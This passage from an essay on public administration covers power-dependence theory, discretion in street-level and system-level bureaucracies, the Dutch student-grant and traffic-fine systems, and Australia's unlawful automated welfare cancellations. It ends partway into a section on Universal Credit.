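# Power Between Officials and Citizens in Digital and Automated Public Services

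## What gives officials power over citizens

People who depend on the state for income, care or protection deal with officials who control what they need. An official is anyone who works for the state and affects how it treats a citizen, including caseworkers, who handle individual people's cases, managers who set targets and designers who specify software. A citizen here is anyone dealing with the state, whatever their nationality, and a claimant is a citizen who applies for or receives a benefit or service. Sociologists and political scientists have studied this relationship since the 1960s, for much of that time in offices where officials and citizens met face to face. Agencies now use software in many of those encounters, and in some cases no official looks at the claim. To judge whether that helps or harms citizens, one has to know where officials' power came from.

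### Dependence

For example, a tenant has lost a job and owes two months' rent, and only one office in the county can grant emergency rent money. The caseworker there can approve the claim, refuse it, or delay it another week by asking for one more document. The tenant has no savings and no relatives to stay with, while the caseworker has many other claims to handle and will earn the same salary whatever happens to this one.

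The standard account of such a relation comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or a group "powerful" without adding over whom. The same caseworker who dominates the tenant may be timid before a supervisor. Power, Emerson argued, belongs to the relation between two parties, and it consists in the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Its source is B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get it, counting what those other ways would cost. Since dependence runs in both directions, the theory has two equations:

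Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Power asymmetry, which Emerson called "power advantage", is the office's power over the tenant minus the tenant's power over the office. The tenant needs the money badly and can't get it anywhere else, so the office's power is large. The office needs little from the tenant beyond truthful answers and some cooperation, so the tenant's power is small but not zero. Emerson left it to empirical research to determine exactly how dependence varies with need and alternatives, so his equations show the direction in which power changes but provide no unit for measuring it.

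Officials can have power in this sense without using it, so even a kind caseworker who never makes an unwelcome demand has it. This power also extends beyond the matter that created it. Someone who depends on an office for rent may tolerate questions about their love life or drinking that they would refuse from anyone else.

Emerson's example of an unequal power relation was a lender with a monopoly. Many home builders need capital, can get it only from that lender, and would welcome a second one. The tenant is in the same position as the builders. If a charity opened a rent fund nearby, the county office would lose power over the tenant, even if its rules and staff stayed the same.

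Finding such an alternative is one of four ways to rebalance an unequal relation. The tenant could also want the money less, in practice by dropping the claim and moving out. The tenant could make the office value the relation more, usually through deference and gratitude, since the tenant has no money to offer. Or claimants could combine, so that the office has to deal with all of them at once. Emerson distinguished these four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until giving way hurts less. For example, a claimant may come to regard rude treatment as normal, but this doesn't reduce the office's power.

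Yeheskel Hasenfeld, a scholar of social service organisations, applied the theory to welfare offices. According to the summary of his work in *They Are Underpaid and Understaffed* (Barnes and Henly, 2018), citizens with more resources use less stigmatising programmes, expect to succeed and believe that they can influence officials. Claimants of means-tested programmes, which are open only to people on low incomes, get vaguer information and face more hurdles, and they have little influence over the caseworker because they lack alternatives. Their position is made worse by the continuing nature of the relationship, which Hasenfeld (2011) stresses in *ワーカー‐クライエント関係*, the Japanese translation of a chapter on worker-client relations. A claimant who disputes a decision must keep dealing with the caseworker who made it, and has reason to fear later consequences.

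The theory fits the tenant well, but it says little about how claimants understand their position. Barnes and Henly interviewed 85 recipients of childcare subsidies in Illinois and New York about bad experiences with the programme. Some blamed the caseworker and others blamed the system around the caseworker, but few thought the agency was discouraging claims on purpose. It is also unclear which claimants give up. The power-dependence view implies that the poorest should keep claiming however badly the office treats them, because they have nowhere else to go. Research on administrative burden (the difficulty of learning about, applying for and keeping a benefit) suggests that the poorest drop out first, though Barnes and Henly found the evidence inconclusive. The two views are partly compatible, because an office can make demands of claimants who depend on it that they may be unable to meet.

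### The caseworker's discretion

Even when the law fixes who qualifies for rent money, a tenant may have to please the caseworker, because caseworkers have discretion, meaning room to choose among outcomes that the rules allow. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), the political scientist Michael Lipsky identified three things that police officers, teachers and lower-court judges share: they deal with citizens constantly, work with a good deal of independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His book-length version, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), extended the argument to welfare departments and other agencies whose caseworkers meet citizens and decide their cases with substantial discretion. Together, these caseworkers' choices become the policy that citizens actually experience.

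More rules do not necessarily leave officials less discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively. He also cites the Boston Housing Authority, which in 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, limited staff to offering applicants places in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Anyone who refused those offers went to the bottom of the list. Although the rule formally left staff nothing to decide, they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, stretched the exceptions, and acted on some files while others went missing. Some project managers did not report their vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the worst flats.

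Lipsky thought discretion would survive such reforms as long as the work stayed complicated and the public wanted officials to respond to individual circumstances. Discretion also benefits the agency because it encourages claimants to believe that their well-being depends on the caseworker.

Having too many cases and too little time shapes how caseworkers use their power over citizens. They develop shortcuts, sorting people into a few categories and responding to the category rather than to each person's circumstances. For example, they treat a tenant as another rent case and overlook the particular landlord and bad luck involved.

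Private firms with too many customers also take shortcuts, but their customers can leave. Lipsky called the clients of street-level agencies "nonvoluntary", including people who apply for welfare voluntarily, because someone with no other income has no real choice about applying. As a result, he wrote, such agencies "usually have nothing to lose by failing to satisfy clients". Demand exceeds supply, so another applicant replaces anyone who leaves, and a welfare department may even win praise for having fewer claimants. Lipsky attributed bad treatment to clients' lack of alternatives rather than to class prejudice or bureaucracy as such. He pointed out that private doctors also neglect patients when doctors are scarce, and become far more attentive when patients can go elsewhere.

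Working conditions also affect whether an office is harsh in using its power over people who depend on it. Barnes, Michener and Rains (2023) studied low-income people enrolled in three American programmes at once: SNAP, which provides food aid; Medicaid, which provides health insurance; and WIC, a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Participants described WIC staff as supportive but their encounters with SNAP and Medicaid staff as stigmatising. SNAP and Medicaid workers reported pressure to process cases quickly and accurately, and several voiced suspicion of what claimants told them.

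### What holds officials back

An official's power over a claimant is mostly authority, which Emerson analysed as power within limits. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer. Likewise, a caseworker can insist on seeing a tenant's lease, but not on a favour in return for a grant. Legislators set much of the limit on officials' authority by deciding benefit levels and eligibility categories, and due process rules restrict what an agency may do to a claimant.

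Managers are supposed to police caseworkers, and they do constrain them, though not always in the claimant's favour. They rarely watch a caseworker at work, so they rely on what they can count. Lipsky retold the sociologist Peter Blau's finding that counsellors at an employment agency turned to the applicants who were easiest to place once the agency began to judge them by the number of people they placed in jobs.

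As part of their professional ethics, social workers learn to reach a shared understanding of the case with the client. Yet NASW Press' *Foundations of SW Practice* (2025), a current textbook, acknowledges that organisations built on shared power remain uncommon in social services "for structural reasons". Even a caseworker who wants an equal relationship with a tenant may be the only one of the two who can release the money.

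American welfare claimants can appeal a decision at a "fair hearing", where someone other than the caseworker decides the dispute. *Seeking Justice* (Lens, 2009) reports that appeal rates vary widely by place. Fewer than 1% of claimants appealed in Texas and Wisconsin and 3.5% in most of New York State, against as many as 21% in New York City. Of those who asked for a hearing, 81% obtained relief in New York City and 43% in suburban Suffolk County, under the same state law and hearing system. Many of the contested decisions therefore did not stand, but claimants choose which decisions to contest, so these figures do not give the error rate for all decisions.

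Lens interviewed 14 claimants in Suffolk County who had not appealed, and found that they often knew that the agency had made a mistake and that they could challenge it, so ignorance does not explain the low appeal rates. They doubted that a hearing inside the welfare system would be any different from the rest of it. Other research that Lens reviews suggests that some people don't appeal because they fear retaliation, and others because they expect so little that they no longer see a refusal as a wrong. The second response is what Emerson calls cost reduction.

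### What citizens can do

Nearly all of the 20 Suffolk claimants who appealed had encouragement from friends, family, other claimants or community organisations. Lens recruited many interviewees through legal services and advocacy groups, so the study probably overstates how much help a typical appellant has. But the pattern fits Lipsky's observation a generation earlier that claimants usually meet the agency one at a time and cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. They therefore rely on the caseworker's word that nothing more can be done. The Welfare Rights Organization, a claimants' movement, overcame this isolation for a time by telling members what the law already entitled them to and campaigning until local offices paid it.

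A claimant acting alone has only small ways to influence a caseworker. Asking questions, complaining or appealing takes up the caseworker's limited time. Caseworkers also like to see gratitude and signs of progress, so a claimant can gain by showing them. Lipsky noted that anger and open demands work only in certain circumstances and seldom for long.

Citizens can vote for the politicians who fund an agency and write its rules, but votes affect the agency as a whole, and far too slowly to help a tenant facing eviction. Bad encounters with officials may also discourage people from voting. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research that links the quality of encounters with government to political participation. *Citizen Control Race at the Welfare Office* (2021) more cautiously treats a connection between everyday dealings with officials and voting as an inference. If the connection holds,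 the citizens with the most reason to change an agency are among the least likely to vote.

### Where software comes in

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines and programmed formats. Agencies have since handed over many such decisions. Software can also change encounters where a human official is still present. Hasenfeld retells a scene that the journalist Jason DeParle recorded in a Wisconsin welfare office. A sobbing woman said that her daughter's boyfriend had hit her on the head with a piece of timber and that she had no food. The caseworker, following prompts on a computer screen, asked about her career goal, her foreign languages, the distance to the nearest bus stop and her hobbies.

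Four technologies recur in welfare and social services, and they do different things to the tenant's claim.

- An online form replaces the paper application and the visit. The tenant types in the details at home, and the website may refuse to accept the claim until the tenant uploads a lease.
- A rule-based automated decision applies fixed conditions to the data. The software compares the tenant's income with the legal limit and issues a grant or a refusal, and no official judges the case.
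- Data matching compares records from two or more databases to find disagreements about a person. The tenant declared no wages in March, the tax authority's file shows some, and the software flags the difference.
- A risk score is a number, computed from past cases, that estimates how likely a person or family is to have some outcome. The office might score every rent claim for the likelihood of an error and send inspectors to the highest.

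Language models can summarise a tenant's file, answer the tenant's questions or draft a refusal letter, but the text they write can be fluent and still get a fact or a rule wrong.

Each technology bears on some elements of power and leaves others alone. Eight of them matter to the tenant.

| Element | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Who chooses the outcome: the caseworker, or the designers who wrote the rule into the software |
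| Information | What the office knows about the tenant, and how much of that the tenant can see |
| Effort | Who fills in the forms, collects the papers and waits |
| Proof | Who must produce evidence, and loses without it |
| Suspicion | Whom the office singles out for investigation, and on what grounds |
| Review | Whether an official examines the software's output and has authority to change it |
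| Contest | How the tenant can challenge a refusal, and with whose help |
| Answerability | Who must explain a mistake, to whom, and with what consequences |

A single change can help the tenant in one way and hurt them in another. Suppose the office starts fetching wage records directly from the tax authority. The tenant no longer has to find old payslips, and an honest claim may go through in a day. But the office now relies on a record the tenant may never have seen, and if an employer entered the wrong month, the tenant may have to prove the mistake.

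## Who decides once a decision is programmed

When a county office installs software that grants or refuses rent assistance, caseworkers no longer decide each claim. Someone must decide in advance how the software treats a tenant with irregular earnings, or one who shares a flat with a cousin. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in large agencies this power had passed from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. Researchers have been testing and amending the argument since.

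### Three kinds of agency

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, described two forms of bureaucracy that they saw replacing Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, caseworkers work through software that structures or proposes their decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, and its designers hold most of the discretion.

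| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of technology | Supports staff by storing data | Leads: assesses cases and passes them along a virtual assembly line | Decides: runs and controls the whole process and communicates with citizens |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |
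| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion | Detailed rules, little discretion | Detailed rules, no discretion in single cases, data exchanged between areas of law |

In a system-level agency, no official takes part in routine cases, and the hundreds of caseworkers who once handled them have gone. The agency still keeps staff to deal with citizens who complain or lodge an objection, along with a help desk, some managers, and the lawyers and designers who maintain the system.

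Bovens and Zouridis made this claim only for "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Much depends on how legislators write the law. A rule in if/then form (if income is below the limit and rent is overdue, then pay) is easy to turn into code, while a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is not. Size and centralisation also matter, because one large agency gains more from a common system than many small independent offices.

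### The Dutch student-grant agency

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and decided how much to pay. The ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They knew most of the students, because mostly the same group applied every year, and they sometimes rang one to ask how things were going. They also awarded a woman less than a man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. The only real check on officials was that their superiors had to sign the decisions.

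At first, computers did clerical work, storing students' details and printing officials' decisions. But printing from templates required fixed categories of decision. These required a standard method of assessment, which determined in advance which facts to ask students for. Growing numbers of applicants also pushed the department to standardize. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision, which the official could accept or reject. The official remained formally responsible but in practice, according to Bovens and Zouridis, "merely pressed a button".

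In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and the old department became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank. Its staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the result. No official reviewed a case unless the student formally objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call this agency screen-level because people still sat at screens entering forms. They reserve the term system-level for the agency after a reorganisation around 1996, when students began to enter their own data and the agency linked its system to those of the tax authority and the municipalities. But the change in who decided had happened ten years earlier, and the reorganisation mainly removed the typists. Students no longer had to impress anyone by then, but they were complaining in large numbers, and the agency's managers thought it had lost sight of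 them.

The second Dutch case, traffic fines, shows more clearly what the law contributed. Before 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, and a prosecutor or judge could later take the circumstances into account. Legislators then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and attached a fixed fine to each. A camera now photographs the number plate, and a central collection agency sends the fine without anyone assessing the case. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law doesn't allow this. As in the first Dutch case, the law and the software changed together, and officials lost their discretion partly because legislators had rewritten the rules into a form that a computer could apply.

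*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers were deciding about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year, and that they decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014. After a birth, the municipality registers the child, its system passes the data to the benefits agency, and the agency's system prepares an application that the parents only have to check. The payment rises automatically when another child arrives. This is a clear gain for a family in ordinary circumstances, who get the money without having to persuade anyone. Officials decided the remaining 23% of applications, which the system had tagged as a fraud risk or which involved another country and incomplete data.

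### What the designer has to choose

Under the student-grant rules, officials could treat a student's parents as "unwilling to pay", which affected whether the parents' expected contribution was deducted from the grant. A caseworker could phone the father and form an impression, but a designer, who will never speak to him, has to write a test that the software can apply to every student in the country.

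The designer could let the software accept the student's own declaration, which is quick but easy to abuse. A court order would be better proof, but few students want to sue their parents. The designer could instead count parents as unwilling after six months without a payment, but then a father who sends a small sum at Christmas could cost his daughter part of her grant. A lawyer could defend any of these readings. Somebody has to choose one before the first application arrives, and that choice will settle cases the designer never imagined.

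Bovens and Zouridis give a real example from the same agency. The designers of the student-finance software built in one interpretation of the travel-expense rules, which an administrative court later rejected. A caseworker who misread those rules would have harmed only the students on their own list, while a misreading in the software affects every student whose grant depends on travel costs. This uniformity has one advantage for citizens, because correcting the code can correct all later cases at once.

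Designers also choose which records to connect. If the grant agency takes incomes from the tax authority, they must agree on what counts as income, and that definition may raise or lower grants even though no legislator voted on it. Zouridis and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax assessment sets a citizen's official income, which then goes into a national database that other agencies use for their own means tests.

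They also think that system builders have gained freedom since 2000. Agencies used to commission large systems. Now self-organising teams of engineers keep proposing small applications and new links, which managers approve or reject one by one. Data analysts have joined the engineers, and the analysts' work includes deciding which kinds of case count as risky.

This makes designers the successors of Lipsky's street-level officials, as Bovens and Zouridis put it, but unlike those officials, designers never meet claimants and so can't come to dislike or pity one. Nor can a claimant influence them, as they might a caseworker, by asking awkward questions or showing gratitude. Ordinary claimants rarely know that a designer made a choice, which is why Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments and the public to be able to inspect the code.

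### Whether caseworkers lose their discretion

The curtailment thesis holds that software leaves caseworkers less room to choose. The rival enablement thesis holds that caseworkers use software as a resource, for instance to get better information about a case, and still apply their own judgement. The political scientist Aurélien Buffat contrasted the two in 2015. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) review the literature since then in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. They find evidence for both theses and broad agreement that the effect depends on the task. Automation shrinks discretion in routine work and can help officials with complicated cases.

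Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different points in the process. A 2004 study of inspectors that Zouridis and colleagues summarised found that information technology reduced the inspectors' leeway, but that they behaved strategically to protect it. This is possible because an official who enters the facts the software needs can influence the result by choosing how to describe the case. A caseworker in the rent office might record the tenant's cousin as a visitor or as a member of the household, and the software would calculate a different grant for each.

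In a 2007 study of subsidies, the Dutch researchers Jorna and Wagenaar similarly found that officials still had discretion but that it had become harder to see. Goldsmith and Yang explain that the system recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. A supervisor reading those records might think the software had removed favouritism when it had only removed the evidence of it. Such records would also have hidden the discretion of Lipsky's Boston housing staff, who got round a strict allocation rule by stretching its exceptions.

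A better case for enablement is SALER, a system that the regional government of Valencia in Spain uses to look for financial irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and decide for themselves what to do. But SALER examines contracts and doesn't propose what a citizen should receive, so it is weak evidence about caseworkers in a benefits office, who work under time pressure and often see a proposed decision on the screen.

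Much of this research also relies on what officials say about their own discretion. Goldsmith and Yang note that the literature has focused more on perceived or "felt" discretion than on the formal rules. Perceived discretion can differ from what the rules allow. A caseworker may feel free because the screen offers five options, without knowing that a designer left out a sixth, or may feel bound by a recommendation that the rules allow them to ignore.

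The most recent evidence comes from the Dutch civic integration programme, where caseworkers still meet people regularly. Migrants with a family or asylum-based residence permit must take language and civics courses and pass exams, and the results affect their right to stay and to become citizens. Municipal caseworkers plan each person's programme and follow their progress through digital systems shared with language schools and central government. For *The Digitalisation of Dutch Civic Integration*, Poelen and van Oers (2026) interviewed 20 of these caseworkers and five language teachers.

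Neither thesis fitted what they heard. Digital tools sped up the work and let caseworkers assess newcomers quickly, but they also added administration, introduced bias and narrowed caseworkers' choices. For example, people with weak digital skills do worse on the intake test, and the result affects their opportunities for the rest of the programme and afterwards. A caseworker who relies on the score may therefore be reacting partly to a person's trouble with computers.

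Poelen and van Oers conclude that discretion changes form, which they describe as "web-level bureaucracy", a term borrowed from a study of Norwegian child welfare. The Norwegian caseworkers had become easier to reach online and could use the digital traces families left to inform their judgements. Poelen and van Oers's Dutch study provides limited evidence about the migrants themselves, because they chose to rely on interviews with caseworkers and teachers. They thought that people with an insecure legal status, whom researchers had already approached many times, needed more careful treatment than the study could give.

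Caseworkers seem to lose the most discretion where the law has an if/then form and the facts come from registers, as with Dutch child benefit. They seem to keep more where someone has to find out the facts by talking to people. Many decisions mix the two, with an official judging one question and the software then applying the consequence. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of expert systems in which most errors occurred where the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too much. They suggest that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three forms.

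### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018, unemployed people in Australia have received income support under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Claimants must carry out "mutual obligations", such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and Services Australia pays the money and decides on penalties. Most claimants deal with a contracted employment services provider, which sets their tasks and records any they fail to complete. The usual payment is between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult is A$978 by one estimate.

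The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the office that investigates complaints about the federal government, explains how a claimant could lose this payment:

1. A claimant who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit.
2. After three demerits the provider interviews the claimant, and after five Services Australia assesses whether the claimant is capable of meeting the requirements.
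3. A claimant whom it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". There the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two.
4. The third failure cancels the payment. The claimant has to apply again and goes four weeks without money.

Cancellation therefore usually came at the eighth failure, as DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* confirms. A Services Australia caseworker then considered whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse. If so, the caseworker recorded this and the payment continued. If not, the caseworker recorded a failure, and the software immediately cancelled the payment.

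When DEWR introduced this system, it matched the law. The Social Security (Administration) Act said that if a claimant had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse, the secretary of the department (in practice, an official at Services Australia) "must" impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". The official now also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response to this failure in this person's circumstances. For example, a claimant might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

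Nobody changed the software, which had no step for the second question. Caseworkers kept answering the first, and the payment stopped as soon as they recorded that there was no excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that caseworkers did not consider the second question on their own initiative either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times in this way, affecting 964 people.

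The case fits the curtailment thesis, but the cause is unusual. Dutch legislators had narrowed officials' discretion to suit automation, whereas the Australian Parliament widened it with the 2022 law. The designers had coded the 2018 law, and the software kept applying it after it was no longer in force, so the outcome did not reflect any designer's reading of the 2022 law. As a result, no one exercised the new discretion for more than two years.

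### How it went unnoticed

DEWR's officials believed that the amendment only described what they were already doing, so they had planned no changes. They told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its purpose was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The policy team knew that the software carried out the cancellations and assumed that the department's lawyers knew it too. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and did not consider its effect on automated cancellations. They later said that their draft was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

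Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, when DEWR sent it a draft of the bill, its officials asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that the two sides had identified no consequences for Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, and no sign that it raised the matter again. The bill went to Parliament a month later. It was large, officials had prepared it in a hurry, and the removal of "must" was a small part of it.

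Routine checks also missed the mistake. Before each release, DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Software can pass a test against business rules even when those rules are out of date. Services Australia did check whether legislation supported its decisions, but its checkers also believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Claimants had little chance of noticing the mistake, because the standard letter stated that they had no reasonable excuse and gave no further reasons.

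External lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September, but thought it knew enough to act by March. In the months after that, the department left claimants to bear the risk that it was breaking the law. It told the Ombudsman about the problem only in late November 2024, and its secretary first gave the figure of 964 people publicly in February 2025.

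The August 2025 report found the cancellations unlawful and recommended that DEWR not resume them until its procedures and software complied with the law. It also found that the department had ignored a safeguard in the same 2022 Act, which required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias in digital employment services. Three years later, the secretary had still not issued it, having delayed it to keep it consistent with wider government work on automated decisions. According to DEWR, the framework was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

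The system had other faults besides the missing question. DEWR had known since April 2020 of an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. That error and a second one affected 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and reported that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

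### Compensation and restart

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined what happened to the 964 people afterwards. DEWR had decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases and, through Services Australia, had paid 604 people a total of A$872,964. The payments averaged about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks' benefit.

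Using the department's own test, officials found that about two-thirds of the people affected should have kept their payment. They made that assessment years later from incomplete files, so the proportion is uncertain, but it is far too large for the change from "must" to "may" to have been a formality.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman still judged the scheme unfair. A cancellation was unlawful even if it might have been lawful with proper consideration, and the claimant had still gone without money for food and rent. DEWR also expected people it had turned down to supply information about events up to three years old, and it required a separate claim for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing.

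First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service. The software cancelled every payment that reached its last step, regardless of claimant, so the imbalance probably arose earlier, when providers recorded failures and officials judged excuses. Both had plenty of discretion at those stages and often used it badly. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the claimants. Common reasons were that a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, or that they had gone to the wrong place or at the wrong time.

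Its capability assessments produced a similar result. From July to September 2024, caseworkers assessed 3,820 claimants and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their provider had set. Most of these findings were based on something new the claimant disclosed. Talking to an official evidently changed many outcomes, though mainly for claimants able and willing to explain their circumstances to a stranger. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised DEWR for supervising the providers poorly.

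DEWR is bringing the penalties back in stages. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, announced the first stage in August 2026 in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, and it began on 26 October. It restored suspensions for people who refuse suitable work, and cancellations for people who fail to "reconnect" after a suspension. Under the reconnection rule, a claimant who misses an obligation has five business days to give a valid reason or make up for it before the payment stops. The claimant then has four weeks from being told how to reconnect before the payment may be cancelled.

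This power differs from the one behind the 964 cases and affects many more people. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by welfare and legal groups, reports more than 80,000 such cancellations in a single year before DEWR paused them in September 2024. DEWR did so after discovering that its software used the wrong dates to count the four weeks, an error that went back to December 2020. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. This is a campaigning organisation's own analysis, but the department accepts that people whose payments it cancelled under this rule between December 2020 and December 2025 may be eligible for compensation.

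Sources disagree about how much an official is now involved between the software's output and its effect on the claimant. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* lists corrected dates and clearer notices among the fixes, and Duggan promised better guidance for decision-makers. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that the restored powers still allow the government to cancel a payment without human oversight.

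The power to cancel for persistent failures, which produced the 964 cases, remains paused. Duggan expects it to return in the first quarter of 2027, once the department has put people into key parts of the decision and made sure they use discretion where the law requires it.

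## Whether fixed rules free citizens from arbitrary power

The Antipoverty Centre wants an official to stand between the software and the claimant. The Dutch student who lost a grant because an official saw him arrive by car had the opposite problem. Software that looked only at his parents' income might have served him better. His case suggests an argument for automation that does not rest on cost or speed:

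1. Discretion lets an official help or harm a citizen at will.
2. Software that applies fixed rules takes this capacity away.
3. Automation therefore makes citizens freer.

### Domination

The argument needs a definition of freedom under which even a well-treated citizen may be unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit supplied one in *Republicanism* (1997). He held that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere arbitrarily in choices the second is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person interfering can do so as they please, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those affected.

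For Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has the capacity to interfere with them at will, even if that capacity is never used. His standard illustration is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the good treatment lasts only as long as the master's good will. The slave would count as free if freedom meant only the absence of interference.

Pettit allowed that withholding something can count as interference. His example was a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. A caseworker who controls the only rent assistance in a county is in much the same position, so refusing a grant may also be interference, even though the official only withholds something.

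Emerson's theory measures how much power the office has over the tenant. Pettit's adds a test of whether that power makes the tenant unfree. An office could have great power without dominating anyone if the law settled who gets the money and tenants could enforce that law. The Dutch student-grant officials failed this test even with the students they favoured. The head of department did not have to ask whose car it was, and a student who came by train would not have known that the car mattered.

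### How officials use their discretion

That incident could reflect a more paternalistic age, but researchers have tested officials more recently by sending offices the same message under different names. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public offices, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs. They signed the emails with names that Americans associate with white or Black people. Offices answered 72% of the emails from white-sounding names, and the rate for Black-sounding names was almost four percentage points lower. Replies to Black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial.

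Counting how often officials reply can miss unequal treatment. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, wrote to every welfare office in Germany and found no clear difference in how often the offices answered people with German and non-German names. But people with non-German names got worse answers, which might discourage them from claiming benefits.

In *The Unequal Distribution of Opportunity*, Olsen, Kyhse-Andersen and Moynihan (2022) tested officials' actual decisions by writing to all 1,698 Danish primary schools as a father who wanted to move his child there. The father had either a typical Danish name or a Muslim one. Schools replied at similar rates to both names, but they clearly accepted the child in 25% of cases when the name was Danish and 15% when it was Muslim. They also asked the father more questions when he had a Muslim name.

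Because the researchers varied the names at random, differences between real families can't explain these gaps. The American gap is small, and none of the experiments followed a benefit claim to its end. Still, the Danish result is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials use their discretion only to respond to individual need.

A program that reads only income and household size cannot treat people differently because of their names, although a risk score computed from past cases can reproduce old prejudices through other variables. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. There is therefore some evidence that software can remove a caseworker's whims, but it is less clear whether it removes arbitrary power.

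### Designers, exceptions and errors

Designers still choose how to turn the law into software, so some discretion remains. But they can't punish a student for his car, and if the agency published its rules, as Bovens and Zouridis wanted, citizens could dispute them more easily than an official's private opinion about cars. An agency can still publish a bad rule and keep it. Under Pettit's definition, publication helps only if somebody can use it to force a change.

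Fixed rules also leave out facts that matter. A program cannot take into account that a student's father has stopped paying unless a designer planned for it. Bovens and Zouridis warned that this rigidity could make decisions arbitrary again, as favouritism once did. They proposed hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rule when it produces a plainly unjust result.

This remedy complicates the argument, because a hardship clause gives officials discretion. An official who may make an exception may also refuse to make one, so the claimant must plead again. Bovens and Zouridis also suggest a charter that would require staff to look at the individual situation of anyone who asks. This would reduce the problem, because citizens would have a right to have their situation considered, though not to a particular answer.

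A software mistake can affect many people. An agency can correct it for all of them at once, but only after someone notices it and acts. That took more than two years with Australia's unlawful cancellations.

### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit shows how these replies work in practice. It is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, with or without a job. A computer at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates each award, mostly from the wages that employers report to the tax authority. Each award covers a one-month "assessment period". The first period starts on the date of the claim, and the monthly dates then stay fixed.

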